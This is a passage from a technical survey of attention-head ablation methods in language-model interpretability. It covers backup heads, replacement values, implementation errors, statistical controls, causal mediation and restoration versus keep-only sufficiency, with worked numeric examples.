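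It is unclear why models repair damage that never occurs in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would favour networks that can compensate. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers improve a running guess, so if one head is removed, a later head that can make the same improvement makes it instead. They also give evidence against this as a general account, since induction heads, for example, do not seem to be repaired.

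### Finding dormant backups

A head that contributes only after others fail has little or no effect to measure in the intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, from July 2026, finds such heads by measuring each one twice. The method starts from a primary set $S$, which contains heads that a researcher already has reason to think produce the behaviour. It then has five steps:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
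2. Ablate each remaining head $u$ on its own and measure the size of the change in the logits, $\mathcal{E}(u)$.
3. Restore those heads, ablate the whole primary set and record the new logits.
4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each remaining head as well. Measure the size of the further change, $\mathcal{E}(u \mid S)$.
5. Rank the heads by the growth in their effect, $\mathcal{E}(u \mid S) - \mathcal{E}(u)$.

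The size of a change is a variance. If ablation changes the logit of token $i$ by $v_i$, and the intact model gives that token probability $p_i$, the size is the average over prompts and positions of

$$\sum_i p_i (v_i - \bar{v})^2, \qquad \bar{v} = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

A change that raises every logit equally has a size of zero, as it should, since it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Changes to very unlikely tokens add little to the size.

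The two-head model shows why both measurements are needed. Let $a$ be the primary head and $b$ its backup, and add a head $n$ that never affects the score. Removing either $b$ or $n$ from the intact model leaves the score unchanged. In the version with slopes, $4(a + b - ab)$, $b$ and $n$ also both have a slope of zero. If they are equally active as well, these three measurements of the intact model cannot distinguish them. After $a$ is removed, removing $b$ lowers the score by 4 points, while removing $n$ still has no effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves the general point with an equivalent example.

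In GPT-2 small, the primary set was the three main heads that copy the right name to the output. Ablating them lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had listed rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

The method ranked the other 141 heads, which takes 284 passes over the prompts. A listed backup had a 94% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen unlisted head. That chance was 67% with the best existing score computed from the intact model. It was 76% when heads were ranked only by their effect after the primary set was removed, because that ranking mixed new importance with importance the heads already had.

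Two controls support the method. When the researchers removed 16 other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depths, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than guessing. The growth in effect therefore depended on which heads were missing, not just on how much damage was done. Holding the scale of the residual stream at its values in the intact model raised the figure from 94% to 98%, so rescaling does not explain the result.

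They also tested whether the top eight heads in the ranking were doing the repair. After ablating the primary set, they fixed these heads' outputs at their values in the intact model, so the heads could not compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90. Doing the same to the eight listed backups lowered it by 0.57, and to eight random heads by 0.27, with wide variation. The ranking therefore included some heads that contributed to the repair but were missing from the original list.

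The evidence is weaker beyond this well-studied case. The growth score agreed with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests covering four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The score also does not account for direction, so a head that becomes more harmful after the ablation can rank highly.

The list of eight is an imperfect standard. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* examined the four listed backups that behave most like the main name-copying heads. Three of them had almost the same effect whether or not the main heads were present, which suggests they were contributing all along. Another head on the list did behave like a backup, and its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31. Yet another changed from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. A score based only on the size of an effect could miss this change, because the effect shrank as it became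 helpful.

The method also needs a primary set of heads to start from. Researchers can often find one in cases of preemption, because backups are usually imperfect and removing the main heads does at least some damage. But with exact overdetermination, ablating any one head leaves the score unchanged, so no head is an obvious starting point. Mueller therefore recommends activating heads where they are normally inactive, as well as ablating them where they are active.

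### Heads whose removal helps

Removing a head can also improve performance. Nam and colleagues' causal head gating looks for such heads throughout a model at once. It fits a gate $g_h$ for each head by minimising

$$-\sum_{(x, y)} \log P(y \mid x; g) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(g_h)$$

The first term is small when the model gives the correct text $y$ a high probability after prompt $x$. The function $\sigma^{-1}$ increases with the gate and is capped at both ends, so a positive $\lambda$ pushes gates open and a negative one pushes them closed. Nam and colleagues run one fit with each sign, both starting from gates fitted with $\lambda = 0$, and call the results $G^+$ and $G^-$.

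| Role | Gate when pushed open, $G^+$ | Gate when pushed closed, $G^-$ | Score | Expected effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | Open | Open | $G^-$ | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Closed | Closed | $1 - G^+$ | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | Open | Closed | $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ | No change |

Redundancy also affects these labels. In the model that scores $4 \times \max(a, b)$, pressure to open leaves both gates at 1, while pressure to close can shut one gate without lowering the score, but not both. One head therefore counts as facilitating and the other as irrelevant, and the starting point of the fit determines which head gets which label. This may be one reason so many heads in Llama 3 models changed roles between random seeds.

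The interfering label was especially unstable. On syntax questions, 51–59% of heads, depending on the model, received it in at least one of ten fits, but at most 0.2% of any model's heads received it in all ten. A single fit is poor evidence that a particular head does harm. Consistently facilitating heads were more common in mathematics, where they made up 18–38% of each model's heads.

To check the labels, Nam and colleagues switched heads off in order of each score. Removing facilitating heads made the correct text less likely, removing irrelevant heads changed little, and removing interfering heads made it more likely. They kept the other gates at their $G^+$ values, so the test confirms what the heads do in the gated model. The same heads may behave differently in the ordinary model, where every head is fully active.

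The effect of replacing a head's output can change sign when other heads are ablated. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports an example from head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, one of two heads that work against the right name. Replacing its output in the intact model raises the logit difference by 1.25, which means the head is harmful there. Once the main name-copying heads have been ablated, the same replacement lowers the logit difference by 0.27, so the head has become mildly helpful.

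"Interfering" also refers only to the task tested. Training could easily have weakened a head that made correct text less likely everywhere, so a head that interferes with one task probably helps with something else.

The heads a model needs for a task can depend on how the prompt presents it. Nam and colleagues fitted gates that stopped a Llama 3 model from doing five word tasks when it received an instruction, while preserving its ability to do them from examples. They then tested a sixth task, turning singular nouns into plurals. Accuracy fell from 98% to zero with an instruction, but only to 92% with examples. Performance from examples held up on only four of the six tasks. When they instead fitted gates to block performance from examples and preserve it from instructions, performance from instructions held up on three.

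## What replaces the removed head, and what is measured

A model can't run without some value in place of a head's output, so every ablation supplies a replacement. The model loses the information the head provided, and the replacement may also push later layers towards a wrong answer. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Whether the head is necessary depends on deletion, but the measured damage includes both effects.

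### Four replacement values

In the formula for the mask, $r_h$ is what replaces head $h$, and the table gives four choices for it. Here $X'$ is a random prompt, drawn independently of the current one, $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction for prompt $x$, and $M(x, a)$ is its prediction when the head's output is $a$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart two predictions are.

| Ablation | Replacement $r_h$ | Question it answers |
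|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | What happens if the head writes nothing? |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}_{X'}[\mathrm{Att}_h(X')]$ | What happens if the head writes its average output on every prompt? |
| Resampling | $\mathrm{Att}_h(X')$ | What happens if the head responds to some other prompt? |
| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}(M(X, a), M(X))$ | How well could the model do if the head wrote the same thing on every prompt? |

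None of these values depends on the current prompt, unlike an output patched in from a prompt chosen to resemble it.

An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the right answer is "Mary" for three quarters of the prompts and "John" for the rest. The head writes a number $a$, which is 4 when the answer is "Mary" and 6 when it is "John". Later layers turn $a$ into a logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", of $4(5 - a)$, so the intact model's logit for the right name is always 4 higher than for the wrong one. The loss in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the ablated model gives the same probabilities as the intact one.

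| Ablation | Value written | Probability of "Mary" | Average loss | Average logit difference for the right name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Almost 1 | 5.09 | 10.0 |
| Mean | 4.5 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| Resampling | 4 or 6 | 0.98 or 0.02 | 1.45 | 1.0 |
| Optimal | 4.74 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.5 |

Replacing the head's output with 0 makes the model almost certain of "Mary" on every prompt, rather than undecided, because 0 is far below anything the head normally outputs. The average logit difference rises from 4 to 10 because "Mary" is right three times out of four. A researcher who looked only at that average would conclude that the head was harmful.

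Resampling uses only values that the head actually outputs, but it does more damage than the mean because it makes the model confidently wrong whenever the other prompt has a different answer. The optimal value carries no information about the current prompt, but it reflects how common each answer is in the task, so the model favours "Mary" about as often as "Mary" is right.

Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage than the optimal constant. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the head always writes $a$, and let $a^*$ be the constant that minimises it. If the replacement is a random value $A$ that doesn't depend on the prompt, the average loss is $\mathbb{E}[g(A)]$, which can't be lower than $g(a^*)$ because $g(a)$ is at least $g(a^*)$ for every $a$. The optimal constant deletes as much information about the prompt as zero, mean or resample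 ablation does, so any extra damage from those methods comes from spoofing.

In a comparison of the methods on the name task in GPT-2 small, each of the 144 heads and 12 feed-forward parts was ablated separately. The average loss was 0.058 with zeros, 0.041 with means, 0.056 with resampling and 0.0035 with optimal constants. For the median component, the loss with the optimal constant was 11% of the loss with zeros and 33% of the loss with the mean. Most of the damage measured with the usual methods was therefore due to the replacement value.

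The choice of replacement also affected which components looked important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from patching in outputs from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

### What each method leaves in or takes out

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting a head's output into two parts:

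$$\mathrm{Att}_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$$

Here $\mu_h$ is the head's average output over a reference set of prompts, and $\delta_h(x)$ is the difference between its output on prompt $x$ and that average. Mean ablation removes only $\delta_h(x)$, while zero ablation removes both. If later layers depend on $\mu_h$ as a constant input, zeroing the head can greatly damage the model's performance even if the head carries no information about the prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda call mean ablation "slightly more principled" because zero has no special meaning in the model.

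But mean ablation can miss effects that a head has on every prompt. If every prompt in the reference set calls for a name, a head that makes names more likely in general will do so through its average output, which mean ablation leaves in place. This is a problem if the claim is about why the model produces a name at all, but not if it is only about why the model chooses "Mary" over "John".

An average can also keep information about the prompt. Suppose a researcher calculates a separate average for each token position, and only one prompt is long enough to have a twentieth token. The average at that position is then the head's output on that prompt. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling the later positions. *Characterize Then Distill*, a study of a model that reads hospital notes, averages a head's output over a single patient's prompt and the model's reasoning about it, so the average may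 keep some information about that patient.

Optimal ablation has drawbacks. A researcher has to find the constant by gradient descent, separately for each task and set of heads. Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, since any value a head could write may convey information to later layers. They also acknowledge that the best constant may activate a mechanism the model doesn't normally use for the task. A small optimal loss shows that the model could do the task without the head's information, but not that it normally ignores that information.

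One small test led to opposite conclusions depending on what replaced the head's output. It used Google's Gemma 2 2B model and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of separate features. One feature became active when a word or phrase occurred for the second time. On sequences that contained a repetition, zeroing one head's output cut the feature's activity by 57%, so the head seemed to drive the feature. But replacing the output with its average over the same kind of sequence raised the activity by 7%.

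The test covered only one layer of one model, and it does not show which result is right. Setting the head's output to zero may have disturbed later computation. Alternatively, the head may respond to every repetition in much the same way, in which case part of that response could have survived in the average. Using an average over text without repetitions would help distinguish these explanations.

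The two methods can also agree. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating five heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6% when zeros replaced the heads' outputs and by 36.3% when means did. Ablating five random heads lowered it by about 6%. The five heads therefore matter for these problems, and the large drop does not depend on using zeros.

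### Activations that do not occur in normal use

Zero may be far from anything a head normally outputs, but other replacements can also put a model into a state it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a circle. Suppose a model's normal states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre.

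Resampling a head can also produce a combination of outputs that never normally occurs, even though the new output is normal for that head and the other heads' outputs are normal for the current prompt. Li and Janson argue that nearly any intervention inside a model has this problem, because the model's components are so closely related that the values of some almost determine the values of others.

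Almost all ablations put the model in an unusual state, so that alone can't make an ablation invalid. Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless departures from the model's normal states, which make no difference to later computation, from pernicious ones. A pernicious departure may activate a pathway that is inactive in normal use, or change some behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure. Which departures count as harmless depends on the claim being tested. Their evidence for pernicious departures comes from artificial examples. They also measured departures in real interventions, but not in head ablation, so it is unclear how often ablating a head activates a normally inactive pathway.

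If replacing the head's output with zeros, means or resampled outputs does similar damage in each case, the damage is less likely to come from one unusual value. This check is only partial, because all three replacements could still disturb the model in a similar way.

### Ablating the wrong thing

The choice of replacement matters only if the code replaces one head's output. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that failed to do this.

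In GPT-2 small, each head produces 64 numbers. The attention layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads into 768 numbers, and the output projection turns these into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. Each number after the projection can contain contributions from all 12 heads, but the code zeroed a block of 64 of them as if the block belonged to one head.

Suppose a layer has two heads that write (3, 1) and (−1, 2), so the layer adds (2, 3) to the residual stream. Removing the first head should leave (−1, 2), but zeroing the first number of the sum leaves (0, 3). This removes the first head's 3 and the second head's −1, but keeps the first head's 1.

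Huang compared this method with the correct one, which zeroes a head's 64 numbers before the projection. The test was a copying task in which the model should continue sequences of the form "A B C D. A B C" with D. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and no head ranked among the five most important under both methods. In DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2 with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001, and again no head was in the top five under both.

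Some checks on the code would miss this mistake. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) correctly ablates heads before the projection and ranks them in several ways. All the rankings must give the same result once every head is removed, which provides a check on the implementation. The faulty code would also pass this check, because zeroing every block after the projection removes the layer's entire output. Huang instead tested the removal of a single head, confirming that its output became zero before the projection while the other heads' outputs stayed the same.

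### Floors and ceilings

Huang also used an arithmetic task, with prompts such as "Q: 7+12=" and numbers from 1 to 20. GPT-2 small got 0 of 200 arithmetic problems right, but 99.5% of 200 copying sequences. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so it would not have shown damage from any ablation on the arithmetic task. Accuracy on the copying task can fall, but only if the ablation is strong enough to change the model's top prediction to another word.

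Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer. On the copying task it averaged −0.83, a typical probability of about 44%. The model was still almost always right, because the correct word only needs to be more likely than every other word. If an ablation lowers the typical probability from 44% to 29%, accuracy may hardly change, but the log-probability falls by about 0.4.

A threshold can exaggerate a head's importance as well as hide it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that one of many small contributors may seem to be all that matters because removing it happens to tip the model into a wrong answer. They generally recommend continuous measures, but these have weaknesses too. Log-probability, for example, is insensitive when the model is already very confident. When the probability of the right answer rises from 95% to 99%, its log-probability rises by only 0.04, although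 its log-odds against all other answers rise by 1.65. The model was not that confident in Huang's copying task.

### Separate data for choosing and testing heads

The largest effect measured among the 144 heads may be partly due to chance. Huang therefore split the 200 copying sequences in half before measuring any head, then used one half, the discovery set, to choose the five heads with the largest effects and the other half to test them.

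The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same in both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974. The effects also held beyond the sequences used to choose the heads. On the held-out half, removing one of the five chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 (95% confidence interval 0.353 to 0.474).

Huang then compared the five heads with two kinds of control, each drawn 1,000 times. Random controls were any five of the 144 heads, and their average effect was 0.029. Layer-matched controls had the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen five but included none of them, and their average effect was 0.051. No draw of either kind had an effect as large as 0.412. The p-value was

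$$p = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1} = \frac{0 + 1}{1{,}000 + 1} \approx 0.001$$

where $B$ is the number of draws and $k$ is the number that matched or exceeded the chosen heads.

This p-value mainly confirms that the ranking of heads is stable. The controls averaged the effects of removing five heads one at a time, not together. The chosen heads had the largest single effects in the discovery half, and the ranking hardly changed in the other half, so other heads had little chance of matching them. The size of the difference, 0.412 against 0.051, is more informative than the p-value.

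### A specificity result that did not hold up

Heads that matter for copying may also matter for other tasks. To test this, Huang measured how much removing the five heads hurt copying, then subtracted how much it hurt arithmetic. The difference was 0.139, so arithmetic lost about 0.27, two thirds as much as copying. For random sets of five heads, the difference averaged 0.011 but varied widely from set to set, and the p-value was 0.078.

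Huang then reran the experiment with 500 examples per task, having decided in advance to report the result whatever it was. Removing the five heads again damaged copying more than either kind of control did. But the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056, and the p-value rose to 0.274. The larger run therefore gives no good evidence that the heads matter particularly for copying.

Three of the five heads are in the first layer, where they receive no output from other heads, so they can't match the earlier sequence the way induction heads usually do. They may supply information that later copying heads need, or help the model process words in general.

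In DistilGPT2, ablating the five heads chosen by the same procedure damaged copying by 0.492 more than arithmetic (p = 0.001). So the method can detect a difference between tasks, but it did not find a reliable one in GPT-2 small.

Arithmetic is a poor comparison for either model, because neither can do it. In GPT-2 small, the right answer had a typical probability of about 1 in 1,700 before any ablation, so ablation only made an unlikely answer less likely. A better test would use a task that the model does about as well as it copies. Huang tried no other control task and used only zero ablation, so part of the damage may have come from zero being an unusual output for a head.

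### How many controls, and matched on what

Many studies compare their chosen heads with one random set, which can be misleading. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied Qwen3-VL-8B, an Alibaba model that answers questions about pictures. Each of their 12 selection rules picked a set of 100 heads based on how much the heads attended to relevant parts of pictures. They then redirected each set's attention to one part of a picture and scored how strongly the answer followed the redirection.

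The 12 selected sets scored between −0.30 and 0.17. Individual random sets with the same number of heads per layer scored between −0.34 and 0.84, so comparing against only one of them could have made almost any selected set look either effective or useless. No selected set did significantly better than its random controls.

Kadir and Sonntag got clearer results when they stopped the heads from attending to the picture at all, which tests whether that attention is necessary. Random sets then had almost no effect, and two of the selected sets did more damage than any of their 250 random controls. Significance also depended on the number of draws. With 20 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is no longer significant after correction for 12 comparisons. With 250 draws, it is 0.004, or 0.048 after the correction.

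A single random draw is sometimes enough for a control, but a researcher can find that out only by drawing more than once. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeated a random control with eight more seeds. In the model OLMo 1B, the results stayed within about one percentage point of each other, but in Pythia 1B, differences between seeds accounted for most of the control's apparent effect.

The result also depends on which properties the control heads share with the chosen head. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), ablating one head in Google's Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much damage as ablating heads with activations of a similar size, but only 1.2 times as much as ablating heads with output projections of a similar size. Most of the head's apparent importance may therefore have come from how strongly it writes to the residual stream.

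Removing random heads as a control can reverse a conclusion. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) tested heads in Geneformer, a model that takes gene activity as input instead of text. Removing up to 50 heads whose attention seemed to reflect how genes regulate each other did no significant damage, but removing random heads did.

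### Effects where nothing is being decided

Another kind of control keeps the same heads but measures their effect in a different place. *Characterize Then Distill* examined Qwen3-14B, a model with 1,600 heads, as it assigned diagnosis codes to hospital notes. Each code begins with a letter that indicates a medical area. The study measured how much each head contributed to the model's preference for the letter it wrote over the other possible letters.

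It then applied the same procedure at random points in the model's ordinary prose, where the model was not choosing a code, and treated a random letter as the answer. The procedure marked 309 heads as supporting that letter and 282 as opposing it, even with a statistical correction meant to keep false discoveries to about 5%. Many heads really do shift the relative scores of letters, so the correction had not failed. But they do this everywhere, which means the shift is not evidence that a head plays a role in diagnosis.

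The study therefore subtracted each head's average effect at these null positions from its average effect at real decisions. As a check, the same comparison between two halves of the null positions found no significant heads. At real decisions about the first letter, 429 heads still had a significantly positive score and 546 a significantly negative one. With so many significant heads, significance alone can't single out a few important ones, so effect size matters more.

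The subtraction works for heads that push scores in the same direction everywhere, but it can fail for heads that make all preferences stronger. Suppose removing such a head halves every preference. At a real decision, a preference falls from +6 to +3, so the head's effect is 3. At a null position, the preference for a random letter might rise from −5 to −2.5, an effect of −2.5. Subtracting the null effect from the effect at the decision gives 5.5, so the correction makes the head look more specific to the decision.

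*Characterize Then Distill* also ablated whole sets of heads, and the results are good evidence for the ranking. Removing the eight highest-ranked heads reduced the preference for the first letter by 62%. Removing eight random heads changed almost nothing, and removing the eight lowest-ranked heads made the preference stronger.

The results were different for larger sets. Removing the top 100 heads reduced the preference by 160%, meaning that the model came to favour other letters, but removing the bottom 100 reduced it by 157%. Removing 100 random heads reduced it by only 9%. A comparison with random sets alone would have missed that removing the bottom heads did nearly as much damage as removing the top ones.

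Identical runs of the model gave slightly different results on the study's hardware, with a standard deviation of 0.046 in the measured preference. The study therefore treated single-head effects smaller than about 0.14 as indistinguishable from zero.

### What a single-head ablation should report

Before a drop in performance counts as evidence that a behaviour depends on a head, a reader needs to know:

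- which head the researcher ablated, at which token positions and at what point in the layer, with a test showing that the other heads' outputs in that layer stayed the same;
- what replaced the head's output, which texts and positions went into any average, and whether another replacement gave a similar result;
- how the intact model performed, and how much a continuous measure such as the logit difference changed;
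- how large the effect was on prompts that played no part in choosing the head, and how much it varied between prompts and between identical runs;
- how the effect compares with those of many other heads, including heads from the same layer and heads that write about as strongly.

A study that claims the head matters for this behaviour in particular also needs to report the effect of the same ablation on another task the model can do, or at positions where the behaviour does not occur.

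## Sufficiency: what copying or keeping a head shows

Researchers use the word "sufficient" for the results of two different tests. In a keep-only test, they leave a few heads intact and ablate all the others, which gives the sufficiency score defined earlier. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024), a study of how GPT-2 medium handles syllogisms, uses the word in this sense. It counts a set of heads as sufficient if the model performs as before when every other head's output is replaced with its average.

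In a restoration test, researchers run the model on an altered prompt, usually called corrupted, and copy in a head's output from a run on the original, clean prompt. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, calls the copied activation "causally sufficient" if the original answer returns. Heimersheim and Nanda write that such activations are "sufficient to restore" the behaviour.

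A head has to do much less to pass a restoration test than a keep-only test. In a restoration test, the rest of the model still works, so the head only has to supply whatever differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. Its output is also copied from a run in which every earlier component processed the clean prompt. In a keep-only test, the head receives averages from the earlier heads, and later components have to turn its output into an answer without the other heads' help. Here, "recovery" means the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs that a copied output closes, and "sufficiency" means only the keep-only score.

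### Causal mediation analysis

The restoration test corresponds to a quantity in causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for tracing how a cause produces its effect. Suppose a drug gives some patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches also affects their disease. Part of the drug's effect on the disease then passes through the aspirin, which is called the mediator.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between a model's input and output. They aimed to link a model's behaviour to the parts responsible for it, which neither probing nor testing the model's predictions can do.

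They applied the method to gender bias, mainly in GPT-2 models. For the prompt "The nurse said that", they divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1.

Write $u$ for the original text and $u'$ for the changed one. Let $y(t, s)$ be the ratio when the model reads text $t$ but the mediator has the value it would have on text $s$. The three effects, averaged over texts, are

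$$\text{total} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y(u', u')}{y(u, u)}\right] - 1, \quad \text{natural direct} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y(u', u)}{y(u, u)}\right] - 1, \quad \text{natural indirect} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y(u, u')}{y(u, u)}\right] - 1$$

For the nurse prompt, the total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

The natural indirect effect is the change in the output when "nurse" stays in the text but one component takes the value it has for "man". The natural direct effect is how much the output changes when "man" replaces "nurse" in the text but that component keeps its value for "nurse". A restoration test measures an indirect effect, with the corrupted prompt as $u$ and the clean prompt as $u'$.

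Vig and colleagues used the nurse prompts only for neurons. For heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, while "was screaming" suggests that "she" is the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and measured the change in the probability of "was screaming" relative to "was caring".

To find a head's indirect effect, they kept "she" in the sentence but gave the head the attention weights it had with "he". This changed how much the head read from each word, but the head still moved information from the sentence with "she". The test therefore measures the effect of changing attention patterns, and copying the heads' whole outputs could have given different results.

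In GPT-2 small, a few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest. Vig and colleagues then built a set of heads by repeatedly adding the one that most increased the joint effect. Ten heads matched the effect of changing all 144 at once, and the first six selected were in layers 4 and 5.

The other 134 heads also contributed, but their contributions roughly cancelled out because many heads reduced the effect. The ten heads matched only the part of the total effect that passed through attention weights. A pronoun can also make a continuation more likely without changing attention, for instance through its own embedding. The researchers got this result from 87 of 160 sentences, after excluding those where the pronoun had the opposite effect and then the quarter of the rest where its effect was weakest.

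A researcher can also use patching to remove the head's contribution, by changing the text but keeping the head as it was. The part of the effect that is lost equals the total effect minus the direct effect. Removal and restoration therefore give the same result only if the total effect equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect. Vig and colleagues found that this was roughly true for heads. When they compared the two results for every head and sentence, the fitted line had a slope of 1.04, although individual cases varied ($R^2 = 0.78$).

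### When removal and restoration disagree

Removal and restoration can also give opposite results. Suppose a model's score is $4 \times \min(a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ each correspond to one head and equal 1 if that head's output comes from the clean prompt and 0 if it comes from the corrupted one. The score is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

Replacing either head's output in the clean run lowers the score to 0, so each head is necessary for the whole behaviour. But restoring either head in the corrupted run leaves the score at 0, because the other head is still corrupted. The table compares this case with heads that contribute separately and with the redundant heads discussed earlier.

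| Score | Points lost by removing $a$ from the clean run | Points gained by restoring $a$ in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| $4 \times \min(a, b)$: both heads are needed | 4 | 0 |
| $2a + 2b$: the heads contribute separately | 2 | 2 |
| $4 \times \max(a, b)$: either head is enough | 0 | 4 |

The drop in score from removing a head minus the gain from restoring it is the cross-interaction defined earlier with its sign reversed. This difference is 4 when both heads are needed, 0 when they contribute separately and −4 when either is enough. One test alone can be ambiguous when the heads are not equally important. Removing a head that supplied the whole score by itself would lower the score by 4 points, as it does when both heads are needed, but restoring it would raise the score by 4 instead of 0.

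Heimersheim and Nanda call the case where both are needed an AND gate. In their imaginary example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer promotes "Prize" when it receives both words. If the corrupted prompt is two random words, removing the head's contribution from the clean run destroys the behaviour, but restoring that contribution in the corrupted run has no effect, because the neuron still does not receive "Peace".

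But if the corrupted prompt replaces only "Nobel", restoring the head is enough, because "Peace" is still there. So a recovery of zero may mean only that the corrupted prompt damaged something else the head depends on.

In real models, removal and restoration often pick out the same heads. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) used mediation analysis to identify three types of head involved in working out an abstract rule. It then ablated the highest-scoring heads of each type, adding more at each step, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When it instead ablated the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, it had to remove almost all the model's heads to cause a similar drop.

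*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) found similar agreement for two heads in a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. When the task involved multiplication, both removal and restoration had their largest effects in layers 12 and 13. But copying some of the clean outputs into the corrupted run at layer 13 made that run worse. The paper suggests that the two runs had already diverged by then, so the later layers may not have been able to use the clean output.

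When restoring single components achieves little, a researcher can restore several together. Zhang and Nanda did this for the feed-forward parts of neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL, using prompts about facts. With groups of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the largest joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the largest sum of separate effects. Some of those layers may depend on each other, as in the AND gate. But Zhang and Nanda measured effects as changes in probability, and the joint change can exceed the sum of the separate changes even when the layers' contributions to the logits simply add up.

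Stöhr and colleagues found a more extreme case in models that answer questions about where objects are in pictures. The first part of each model, the vision encoder, turns the picture into vectors that the language part takes as input. In two of the three models, no single encoder head had a recovery above 0.025. Yet restoring the encoder's entire output gave a recovery of 0.98 to 1.0.

The encoder was therefore essential, although no individual head in it seemed to matter. Its heads do not necessarily depend on each other, because the encoders in those two models have 384 heads each, and many small, separate contributions could add up to a large one.

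### A head that restores the answer but cannot work alone

The language parts of the same models show how much the results of restoration and keep-only tests can differ. Ablating 7 of the 832 heads in Ministral3-3B left less than 10% of the behaviour, but across the three models sufficiency exceeded 0.5 only when 71–100% of the heads were left intact.

The contrast between copying a head and keeping it is sharpest in Google's Gemma3-4B, whose language part has 272 heads. When Stöhr and colleagues copied in the output of the most influential head, recovery was about 1.0, meaning that the model's whole preference for the original answer was restored. Removing the head left less than 10% of the behaviour on most datasets and reversed the model's preference on some, because other heads had the opposite effect. But when they kept only this head and ablated the other 271, sufficiency was close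 to zero.

A chain of heads can produce all these results. Suppose head $b$ finds the relevant information and passes it to head $a$, which writes the answer. Removing either head destroys the behaviour. Restoring $a$ brings it back, because the copied output already contains what $b$ found. But keeping only $a$ intact fails, because $a$ no longer receives that information from $b$. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about the neuron in their Nobel example, where copying that neuron's value alone restores "Prize" because the value already reflects both words.

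The influential Gemma head for left–right and above–below questions is about halfway through the language part. A recovery of 1.0 means that the head's output contains all the information needed to switch the answer, but earlier components may have produced much of that information.

Sufficiency near zero is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the keep-only test hardly distinguished the chosen heads from random ones. Stöhr and colleagues repeated their tests with the heads in three random orders. Sufficiency passed 0.5 only when 70–100% of the heads remained, about the same as when heads were ranked by recovery. The low scores may therefore reflect damage from ablating most of the model.

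Removing heads distinguished them much better. To eliminate 90% of the behaviour, the researchers typically had to ablate 25–50% of the heads in random order, but at most about 1% when they started with the heads with the highest recovery.

For some purposes, a head does not have to work alone. Stöhr and colleagues tried to improve the models' answers by amplifying the part of a head's output that distinguishes opposite positions, such as left and right. Average accuracy rose by 7.9 percentage points in Gemma (1 head amplified), 6.5 in Ministral (7 heads) and 1.4 in InternVL3.5-4B (12 heads). Amplifying the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reproduce the gains.

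### A head that is sufficient but not necessary

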